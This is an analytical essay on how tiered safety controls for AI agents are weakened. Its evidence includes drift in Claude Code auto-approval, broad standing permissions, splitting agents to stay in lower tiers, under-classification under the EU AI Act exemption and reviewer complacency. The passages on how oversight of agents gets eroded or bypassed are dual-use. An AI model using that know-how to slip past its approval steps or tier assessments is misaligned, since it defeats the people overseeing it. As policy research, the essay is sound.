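How much carelessness a label causes should depend on what people believed before they saw it. An employee who has been checking every summary against the contract may stop after seeing the label, while one who already considers the summariser harmless learns nothing from it. This is an inference from evidence about medicine bottles, since no experiment has yet compared employees who saw such a label with employees who didn't.

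### How an agent outgrows its tier

If the firm connects the summariser to email, or lets it file documents without asking, each change can seem too small to justify a new assessment. The agent then gradually takes on riskier work under controls chosen for its original task.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on this kind of drift. It covers how people use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. In the table, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user cuts it off.

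| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with around 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |
| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on highly complex tasks |
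| Human interventions per Claude Code session, Anthropic staff only | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Full auto-approval removes that step for a whole session, which would move the agent from Level 3 to Level 4 in Gartner's scheme. The figures show how much an agent's freedom can grow in ordinary use, even when no new safeguard prompts the change. However, few firms would put an agent with these powers in their lowest tier, and Anthropic's users were not responding to a tier scheme.

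One reading is that users become less careful because they see the agent succeed many times, get tired of approving its actions, and stop checking them. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which users switch from approving actions to monitoring them. New users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse to approve a bad action, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

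The rise in interruptions gives the second reading some support, since users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But it is weak evidence that they catch as many mistakes as before, because many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons for interruptions, the largest group, at 32%, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone.

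Harder tasks could also raise the interruption rate, as Anthropic points out. Suppose that users interrupt only when they notice a mistake. If new users' tasks go wrong in 10% of turns, an interruption rate of 5% means they catch half of the mistakes. If experienced users' tasks go wrong in 20% of turns, a rate of 9% means they catch only 45%. Experienced users would then interrupt more often but miss a larger share of mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the difference between the same two rates as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

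Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, perhaps because the agent needed less help.

The figures for customers' agents are harder to explain as a change in supervision style. The share of tool calls with no human involvement rises from 13% on the simplest tasks to 33% on highly complex ones. The real shares may be higher, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's examples include writing a compiler, which is mostly harmless, and finding unknown security flaws, which may be dangerous.

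A second study suggests that some of the extra freedom is deserved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, while each instruction from an expert led to about 12. About 15% of novice sessions had a success that the records could confirm, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people of intermediate skill or above. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent.

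The same study gives a clearer example of drift in how people use an agent. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying it and changing its configuration, rose from 14% to 21%. A deployment mistake can reach customers immediately. If a firm had assessed the agent in October as a tool for fixing code, that assessment would have been out of date by April, even if nobody had changed the agent's permissions.

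### Why the usage data cannot show cause

Claude Code's default setting could by itself produce much of the rise in auto-approval. Everyone starts with manual approval, so people who always wanted less of it have to find the auto-approval setting first. If auto-approval had been the default, some users would presumably have switched it off, and its use might have fallen with experience.

The users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. Anthropic's figures on auto-approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in mid-February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or found it tedious to approve everything, were probably more likely to quit before reaching that number.

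This kind of selection could double the auto-approval rate even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and the other 800 never do. If 120 of the 200 and 180 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, and everyone uses the agent equally often, auto-approval rises from 20% of sessions among new users to 40% among those who stay. The real increase probably comes from a mix of selection, the default setting and growing trust, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

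Whatever its cause, drift is still a problem for a firm that has to keep its tiers accurate, because the agent has more freedom than it had at first. But nobody can use these figures to estimate an offset share, because that requires knowing how much of the change a control caused.

### Whether deployers are holding back

Trammell's model predicts a large offset only where fear of disaster keeps use well below what the deployer would otherwise choose. Anthropic found what it calls a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. On the surface, this resembles the restraint in Trammell's model.

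Anthropic supports its case partly by comparing Claude Code use with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The comparison is loose, as Anthropic says, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish it much faster.

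The trend over time is better evidence. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out, which suggests that users had not been giving the earlier models all the work they could do. (It then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.)

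But people can underuse an agent for reasons other than fear. Most may have only short tasks to give it, and some never change the default settings. A 50% success rate is also a good reason to keep tasks short, and usage logs and tier labels won't improve it. The overhang shows that deployers have room to expand their use of agents, but not that a safeguard or a reassuring label would lead them to do so.

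Caution may matter more outside software. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of customers' tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that people can test code before they release it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Firms in those fields may be holding back because they can't easily tell when an agent is wrong, although some may just not have found a use for one. If caution is the reason, a "low risk" label could have its largest effect in the fields where mistakes are hardest to spot.

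So far, most of the work agents do seems to carry little risk. Anthropic judged that 80% of the tool calls it examined came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

### When developers leave safety to the deployer

A light standard can also change the behaviour of the companies that build agents. In the weak-regulation model of Laufer and colleagues, a regulator, a developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's system move in this order:

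1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the system to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adds more safety work, or leaves the system as it is.

Either company can also withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue rises in line with the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share the revenue equally, each company earns

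profit = ½ × final safety − (own safety work)²

With no rule, each company adds safety up to a level of 0.25, where adding a little more would cost as much as it earns. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the product's safety reaches 0.49. The product is already at 0.50, but the developer can now stop doing safety work altogether. The specialist then has to supply all 0.49 itself, and it will, because its share of the revenue, 0.245, exceeds the cost of about 0.240. The developer also collects 0.245 and has no costs, so its profit rises by almost a third, while the product's safety falls to 0.49.

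Without the rule, if the developer had cut its safety work to zero, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's profit would have dropped to 0.125. The rule makes the cut profitable because it guarantees that the specialist will make up most of the difference.

The drop is larger under some weaker rules. The following table applies the formulas to several of them, keeping the equal split.

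| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
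| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A very weak rule has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. In this example, the rule backfires only between 0.375 and 0.50, and at worst the product loses about a quarter of its safety. Above 0.50, a rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer takes nearly all of the profit and does just enough safety work to stop the specialist from withdrawing.

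The joint rule in the last row doubles the product's safety and leaves both companies better off than with no rule. Each would willingly do more if it could count on the other to do the same. Without a rule, the other company can't rely on the specialist's promise to do more, because the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule backfires under any revenue split that gives each company a share. The range of harmful rules widens as the developer's share grows. They find the same pattern in simulations where the companies also choose how well the product performs.

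How well this applies to a tier scheme depends on who sets the standard. A developer won't change its product because one customer has put a contract summariser in a low tier. It might if a regulator, or an industry standard that most customers follow, required every deployer to run basic tests on low-tier agents, since the developer could then leave those tests to its customers. Similarly, the central IT team that supplies an agent within a large firm might test it less if the tier scheme makes each department run its own checks.

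In the model, rules do damage when they are set a little below what companies already achieve. A requirement to keep a usage log may be too weak to change a developer's plans, but Gartner's lowest level also includes functional and security testing, and requiring that seems more likely to change them.

The model leaves out some things that would restrain a developer. It has only one developer, so customers cannot switch to a safer rival. A developer that sells the same AI model for both contract summaries and payments would also find it hard to cut safety for the summary customers without losing the payment customers. But the companies in the model care about safety only because it brings in revenue, so they would have even less reason to prevent harm to outsiders that doesn't affect revenue.

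### How much growth cancels a safety gain

If every low-tier agent carries the same risk and a control cuts the harm per agent by a fraction f, total harm returns to its old level when the number of agents grows by

f ÷ (1 − f)

| Fall in harm per agent | Growth in agents that cancels it | Extra agents for a firm that has 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | About 11 |
| 10% | 11% | About 22 |
| 25% | 33% | About 67 |
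| 50% | 100% | 200 |
| 80% | 400% | 800 |

Light controls belong near the top of this table. Suppose the firm's 200 low-tier agents each cause 0.05 incidents a year, or ten in total, and the controls cut the total by 10%, to nine. About 22 more agents would bring it back to ten, as would 5% more agents that each do 6% more work. In either case the offset share would be 100%, but the lost benefit would be only one incident a year.

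Drift could do more damage while affecting far fewer agents. If three of the 200 agents gain permission to email clients, and each then causes 0.5 incidents a year, the total rises from nine to about 10.4, even though the firm has no more agents than before and the other 197 are as safe as the scheme intended.

The average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. If all 200 agents run on the same model, a faulty update could make many of them fail in the same week. Adding agents then increases the size of the worst failure as well as the expected number of incidents.

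Growth in the number of agents counts as an offset only if the controls or the label caused it. Agents are spreading quickly for other reasons, including lower costs and better models. If the firm would have gone from 200 agents to 300 without the tier scheme, the fair comparison is with 300 uncontrolled agents. The scheme would then have to lead the firm to add about 33 more agents to cancel out a 10% fall in harm per agent.

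## Whether heavy controls on high-tier agents lead deployers to avoid them

A usage log costs a department almost nothing, so hardly anyone has a reason to avoid it. But a firm that puts its payments agent in the top tier may have to pay for outside validation, wait for the board's approval and have a clerk approve every payment. Deployers who find this too expensive or too slow can respond in four main ways.

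| Response | Example with the payments agent | Avoidance or compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the agent in a lower tier | The assessor records its payments as easy to reverse | Avoidance |
| Splitting it into several milder agents | One agent chooses the payee, another sets the amount and a third sends the money, each with its own assessment | Avoidance |
| Relaxing the control in daily use | The clerk gives the agent standing permission to pay regular suppliers | Avoidance if the clerk is tired of approving, compensation if the clerk relies on another safeguard |
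| Turning to unapproved tools | A department gives its invoices to an agent that the firm has never assessed | Nearly always avoidance |

The last column depends on the motive. Avoidance would stop if the control took no time or money, and compensation would not.

A firm can legitimately move an agent to a lower tier by making it less dangerous. If the firm takes away the agent's power to pay new suppliers, and the agent then qualifies for lighter controls, the scheme has worked as intended. The move reduces safety only if the agent is still as risky as before.

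Nobody seems to have measured how deployers respond to tiered controls on agents, but economists have studied how firms behave near the thresholds of other rules.

### Cars that gained weight

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier new cars. The targets fall in steps as weight rises, so a few extra kilograms can make a car's target much easier to meet. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 to see whether carmakers took advantage of this.

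They counted the models in each 10-kilogram band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the steps. The curve estimates how many models would have had each weight if the steps hadn't mattered. At 1,520 kg, where the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, there were almost four times as many models as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kg more than eight times as many. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain except by the rule.

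Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. The added weight made these cars burn more fuel, which the rule was meant to prevent. It also made them more dangerous to people outside the car, a harm that Ito and Sallee value at roughly $1 billion a year. Avoiding a control can therefore cause new harm as well as weaken the control.

The new schedule had more steps, with smaller drops between them. At 1,540 kg the target fell by only 1.2 kilometres per litre, and there were 2.7 times as many models as predicted, compared with almost four times at the nearest step in the old schedule. This is consistent with smaller steps leading to less avoidance, but the comparison covers only one pair of steps, and the government also began a subsidy for individual models in 2009.

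### Firms that reported 49 employees

French law places extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, such as setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms spiked at 49 employees and fell sharply at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

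Garicano and colleagues concluded that productive firms were staying small to escape the rules. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, hiring the fiftieth worker adds an immediate cost of about a fifth of an average worker's annual wage, on top of that worker's pay.

But employers report the number of employees on their tax forms. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated those numbers from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest miscounting would not produce.

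The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *reported* number passed 49. Employees and unions could look up the reported number but had no practical way to calculate the legal one, and in practice firms faced no penalty for putting a false figure on the tax form.

Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to matter much, partly because workers are hard to hide and France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also report that payroll data give similar estimates of the cost, which depend less on the spike than on a shortage of firms at every size above 50. In a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu find signs that the threshold has only limited effects on growth. Misreporting is the better explanation of the spike, but the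 total cost of the rules remains in dispute.

A firm's register of agents is probably more like the French tax form than the weight of a Japanese car. A scale gives a car's weight, but rating an agent's autonomy or the reversibility of its actions takes judgement, and the person who fills in the register often wants the agent approved. If the security team then applies whatever controls the register calls for, a single entry that understates the agent's risk is enough to remove them.

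### Splitting a company to stay small

Firms can also get below a threshold by dividing themselves up. Garicano and colleagues found the spike at 49 even among French firms that belonged to no larger group, so splitting can't be its main cause. Better evidence of splitting comes from Japan, which introduced a value-added tax in 1989. Companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen could use a simplified method to calculate what they owed, and many kept part of the tax they had collected from customers. The owner of a large company could therefore qualify for this method by splitting it into several small ones.

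Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, estimated that the tax prompted 10.7% to 12.7% of the new companies that Japanese corporate groups founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Much of the response came within a year and a half. A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to prompt a split, at least for smaller groups. The tax code's provisions against splitting were weak. Firms often separated their transport divisions, which could already run fairly independently, so the split cost them little.

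Splitting an agent is easier than splitting a company because it doesn't require a new legal entity or separate accounts. Suppose one agent can read client records but can't contact anyone outside the firm, and another can email clients but can't see the records. Each might deserve a moderate tier. But if the first can pass its output to the second, the pair can leak the records, and an assessor who reviews each agent separately may miss that risk.

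Splitting one agent into several sometimes makes a system safer. Many firms have one clerk prepare a payment and another release it, and two agents could divide the work in the same way if the second independently checks what it receives. Splitting counts as avoidance only when the new agents together can do everything the original could, under lighter controls.

### Banks that rate their own borrowers

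The closest parallel to self-assessed tiers comes from banking. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Before 2007, the capital requirement was the same for every loan in a broad category. The international standard Basel II then let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

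*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines Germany's introduction of capital requirements based on banks' own risk models. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models, and banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

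Banks' risk estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements, which reduced those requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had just been bad at forecasting, the estimates that affected capital and those that didn't should have been equally wrong. Interest rates on the loans with lower estimates were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. The gap was also larger at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates.

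Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if the rules had used actual default rates. The banks that adopted the new system also increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't. A firm that avoids controls by getting its agents into a lower tier could similarly use the money it saves to run more of them, even if nobody feels any safer.

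The banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, since a borrower's estimate did not change significantly when its loan moved to the new system. But in 2010, the estimates for loans made after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans made just before it. Similarly, a firm might score its existing agents honestly when it adopts a tier scheme, then gradually score more generously as new agents arrive from teams that know which answers lead to heavier controls.

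In all these cases, firms changed whatever was easiest to change. Ito and Sallee mention another example, from research on the US Clean Air Act, which restricts industry in polluted counties but exempts small firms. The researchers found that firms moved to unregulated counties, but found no evidence that firms manipulated their size. Deployers would probably find it easiest to change an agent's description, its settings, or where one agent ends and the next begins.

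### A sharp step compared with a gradual slope

At a tier boundary, a small change in an agent's assessment makes a large difference to its controls. Suppose a firm scores its agents from 0 to 100, and controls cost $2,000 a year for an agent that scores below 50 and $12,000 for one that scores 50 or more. Lowering a score from 51 to 49 saves $10,000 a year, while lowering it from 70 to 68 saves nothing. If controls instead cost $200 a year for every point, a two-point reduction would save $400 a year at any score.

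Understating a score has costs, such as extra paperwork and the chance of getting caught. If these come to $500 a point, nobody gains by understating a score under the slope, because each point saves only $200. Under the step, it pays to understate any score from 50 to 68, since getting from 68 down to 49 costs $9,500 and saves $10,000.

The slope works less well than the step if owners can easily understate their agents' scores. At $100 a point, every owner gains by taking off as many points as possible, including owners of low-scoring agents, who had no reason to cheat under the step. The German banks were in roughly this position. Their capital requirements rose gradually with estimated risk, supervisors found the models hard to check, and banks understated risk across the whole range.

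Researchers can also detect avoidance more easily at a step than on a slope, because only a step produces a cluster on the favourable side. Behn and colleagues could detect the understatement only because they had other estimates and actual defaults for comparison.

Controls set by tier do not increase with risk inside the tier. In *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (2020), Efing found that between 2007 and 2012, German banks tended to choose the highest-yielding securities among those with the same capital requirement. Banks with little capital to spare did this most. The securities they chose later had more missed payments and larger losses. In an earlier version, *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework* (2016), Efing estimated that this choice let such banks earn four times as much on the capital the rules required. A manager whose agent is already in the top tier might likewise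 give it every permission the tier allows, since the controls would stay the same.

None of these studies gives an offset share for agents, and the share of agents that end up in a lower tier would be a poor substitute. Suppose a firm has 20 high-risk agents that would cause 100 incidents a year, and heavy controls prevent 60% of them. Two of the agents, which account for 30 of the incidents, end up in a lower tier whose controls prevent almost nothing. The firm then has 58 incidents instead of the expected 40, so the offset share is 30% even though only 10% of the agents changed tier. If those two had been the agents that caused the fewest incidents, the offset share would have been much smaller.

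### The self-assessed exemption in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, firms partly decide for themselves whether their systems fall in the high-risk tier. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits.

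A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) accepts this if the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
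- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. The provider is usually the developer, but a deployer that builds its own recruitment agent is also the provider and so assesses its own work. The provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes into use and show it to the authorities if they ask, but it doesn't need prior approval. An authority that finds a system in the wrong tier can order corrections, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

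An agent that sorts job applications by vacancy and removes duplicates performs a narrow procedural task and probably qualifies. If a recruiter then asks it to put the most promising applicants first, it is evaluating people and almost certainly doesn't qualify, though the software might be the same and only one instruction has changed. Many real agents will fall between these two, and whether they qualify will depend on what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory".

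The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a page from a compliance software vendor. The European Commission had also proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the Council kept a registration duty in their May 2026 agreement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

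Registration matters because regulators, journalists and competitors can see when a provider claims the exemption for a doubtful system. French firms faced little risk of exposure because outsiders could see their reported headcount but not the true one. But a database entry relies on the provider's own description, and firms that never considered whether the Act applied to them won't appear in the database.

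No enforcement record yet shows how firms use the exemption, because the duties it lifts haven't started. The banking evidence gives some reason for concern. German banks understated risk even though supervisors approved their models in advance and could later compare the estimates with actual defaults. A claim that an agent doesn't "materially influence" decisions gets no advance approval, and no later event plainly proves it wrong. But banks had billions of euros of capital at stake, and many providers will have far less to gain.

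Removing the exemption could also cause avoidance. The recruiter's filing agent would then be subject to the same requirements as an agent that ranks applicants, and some firms would probably go back to using a general chatbot that nobody had assessed for recruitment.

### Approval prompts in daily use

The best data on how people treat a burdensome control come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Until then, Claude Code asked users by default to approve individual actions, much as Gartner's scheme requires at Level 3.

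| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Prompts about a single action that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active command-line users who have written a standing permission | 49.5% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts off | 25% |

A 97% approval rate could come from users who read the prompts or from users who have stopped reading them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts ask for something the user should refuse. A careful user who refuses those 20, and ten harmless ones out of caution, approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average catches fewer than one of the 20. An experiment that Anthropic ran with paid testers suggests that the careless user is more typical.

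The response to plans shows that users will object when Anthropic's agent asks them about something they care about. A plan comes up once per task, before the agent has done the work. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that users give more thought to a few decisions about the whole task than to dozens of small ones, as defenders of tiers would expect. It doesn't mean that users are 13 times as careful with plans, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach, while a single command usually offers less to disagree with.

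Standing permissions are better evidence of avoidance, because writing one takes deliberate effort. A narrow permission can be sensible, as when a developer permanently allows a harmless test that they would otherwise approve 40 times a day. But nearly all the users who had written a standing permission had at least one broad enough to cover almost any command. As of June 2026, the share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

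In a formal scheme, a broad standing permission would effectively move the agent from Level 3 to Level 4, while the register still listed it at Level 3. The firm would still believe that a person approved each action. This resembles the French case, except that the paperwork was correct when the firm filed it.

The users' motives are harder to establish. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automated check to end the "permission fatigue" that was leading engineers to turn off approval altogether. That is avoidance, but it is one customer's story in an announcement promoting the check. Other users may have switched prompts off because they run the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. That would be compensation, and it may be quite reasonable. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two groups.

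Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and agents that stop less often can do more work for its customers. This doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but another company might have taken the same 97% as a sign that the agent rarely asks for anything objectionable.

It is harder still to draw conclusions about formal tiers. These users were not in a tier scheme, and many of those who had to answer the prompts could turn them off. In a firm with a tier scheme, the security team might lock the setting so that the clerk who approves payments can't change it. The clerk would be just as tired of the prompts, and might approve them without reading them, ask for the agent to be reclassified or find another tool. Locking the setting would stop one kind of avoidance but might increase the others.

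The figures also come from coding, where users can often test or undo the agent's work. People may be more patient with a prompt to approve a $40,000 payment to a supplier. Without a comparable group of users who saw fewer prompts, nobody can say how much of the avoidance came from the burden of prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that people had become less careful, that the agent had improved, or that the mix of users and tasks had changed.

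### Agents outside the scheme

Employees who use unapproved agents bypass all of the firm's controls. If a department finds the approved payments agent too slow and gives its invoices to an outside agent, the firm loses the approval step, the transfer limit and the log.

This makes unapproved use potentially the most damaging of the four responses. It is also the hardest to measure, because employees have a reason not to admit to it. Companies that sell software to detect unapproved tools benefit from reporting high numbers, so their surveys deserve some caution.

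Even if every employee answered honestly, a survey would show only how common unapproved agent use is, not how much of it heavy controls cause. Suppose 30% of employees said they used an agent their firm hadn't approved. Some would have no approved agent to use, some would not know the rules, and others would prefer a tool they use at home. Heavy controls account for only the employees who would have used an approved agent if its controls had been lighter. Strict rules could also reduce unapproved use by making employees aware of the danger, so heavier controls may not increase it overall.

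Whether employees can leave the scheme probably depends on what the agent needs access to. Anyone with a browser can paste a contract into an outside chatbot, but an outside agent can't pay a supplier until someone gives it access to the bank account, and the bank or the finance department may refuse. Unapproved use may therefore be more common for work that needs only information than for work that needs the firm's own systems. The danger is greatest where an employee already has that access and can pass it on, as a finance manager with a bank login could.

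## Whether reviewers stop paying attention when safeguards look reliable

A firm can put its payments agent in the right tier, lock the approval setting and still get little protection, because the clerk reviewing its payments may approve them without reading them. Economists tend to treat this as a choice: the clerk weighs the effort of reading against the small chance of a bad payment. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue instead that people struggle to keep watching for something that almost never happens, even when they mean to.

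Holding the clerk accountable for mistakes should make the clerk careful again if the clerk is choosing to save effort. If the clerk's attention has failed, the clerk will feel worse about the mistakes but keep making them.

### Complacency, automation bias and vigilance

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that most definitions count poor monitoring as complacency only if it lets failures through. By those definitions, a clerk who skims an agent's payments is not complacent if the agent never makes mistakes, or at least nobody can show that the clerk is.

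Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can cause omission errors, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate invoice because an AI agent did not flag it. It can also cause commission errors, as when the clerk approves a payment to the wrong account because the agent proposed it, even though the supplier's file shows a different account number.

People get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch, whether or not a machine is involved. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes this decline in vigilance from complacency. The clerk could suffer from both on the same afternoon. A break should help with tired attention, but the clerk will still be just as reassured by the agent's five hundred correct payments.

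### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

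After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, regardless of the routine's reliability.

A payments agent with a steady record may be harder to supervise than an erratic one, especially for a clerk who approves payments between other tasks. A firm that tests its approval step on clerks with nothing else to do will probably overestimate how well that step works.

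Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If a firm's clerks fail to catch a bad payment, sending them on a course is therefore unlikely to help much.

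*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured the errors people make when they rely on an imperfect aid. Eighty students did a flight task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always right.

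The aid still helped overall, raising the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses than students without it. They lost about 2.3 of that gain by missing events that the aid failed to announce, which puts the offset share at roughly 20%. Including the wrong instructions they followed raises the share to roughly 55%. Both estimates depend on how often Skitka made the aid fail, because a more reliable aid would have given students fewer chances to go wrong.

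Some of Skitka's results are hard to explain if the students were making a calculated choice. They underrated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also steered no better than the other students, so they don't seem to have shifted the attention they saved to steering, and they reported trying just as hard. An economist could reply that the students got their course credit however well they did, so even a little daydreaming was worthwhile.

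### Checking less as a sensible saving

In the economic account, a reviewer checks an action only if

chance of an error × chance that a check catches it × reviewer's loss if it goes through > cost of the check

Checking less is sometimes the right response to a better agent. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the agent's payments is bad, each bad payment costs the firm $10,000, and a careful check catches 90% of them. Each check is then worth $9. If it takes five minutes and costs $3 of the clerk's time, the firm should have every payment checked. If the agent improves until only one payment in 10,000 is bad, a check is worth 90 cents, and the firm would do better without it.

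Checking a payment is worth less to the clerk than to the firm. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, and missing a bad one means an unpleasant meeting that the clerk would pay $100 to avoid, each check is worth only 9 cents to the clerk. The clerk will skim even though the firm wants careful checks, which is a case of moral hazard.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that faces this problem. Letting an AI system decide may bring the choice closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation also needs to motivate a person to study the options. When the person's effort matters, the organisation is more likely to leave the decision with them and to invest less in making the AI reliable. It may even adopt a biased AI.

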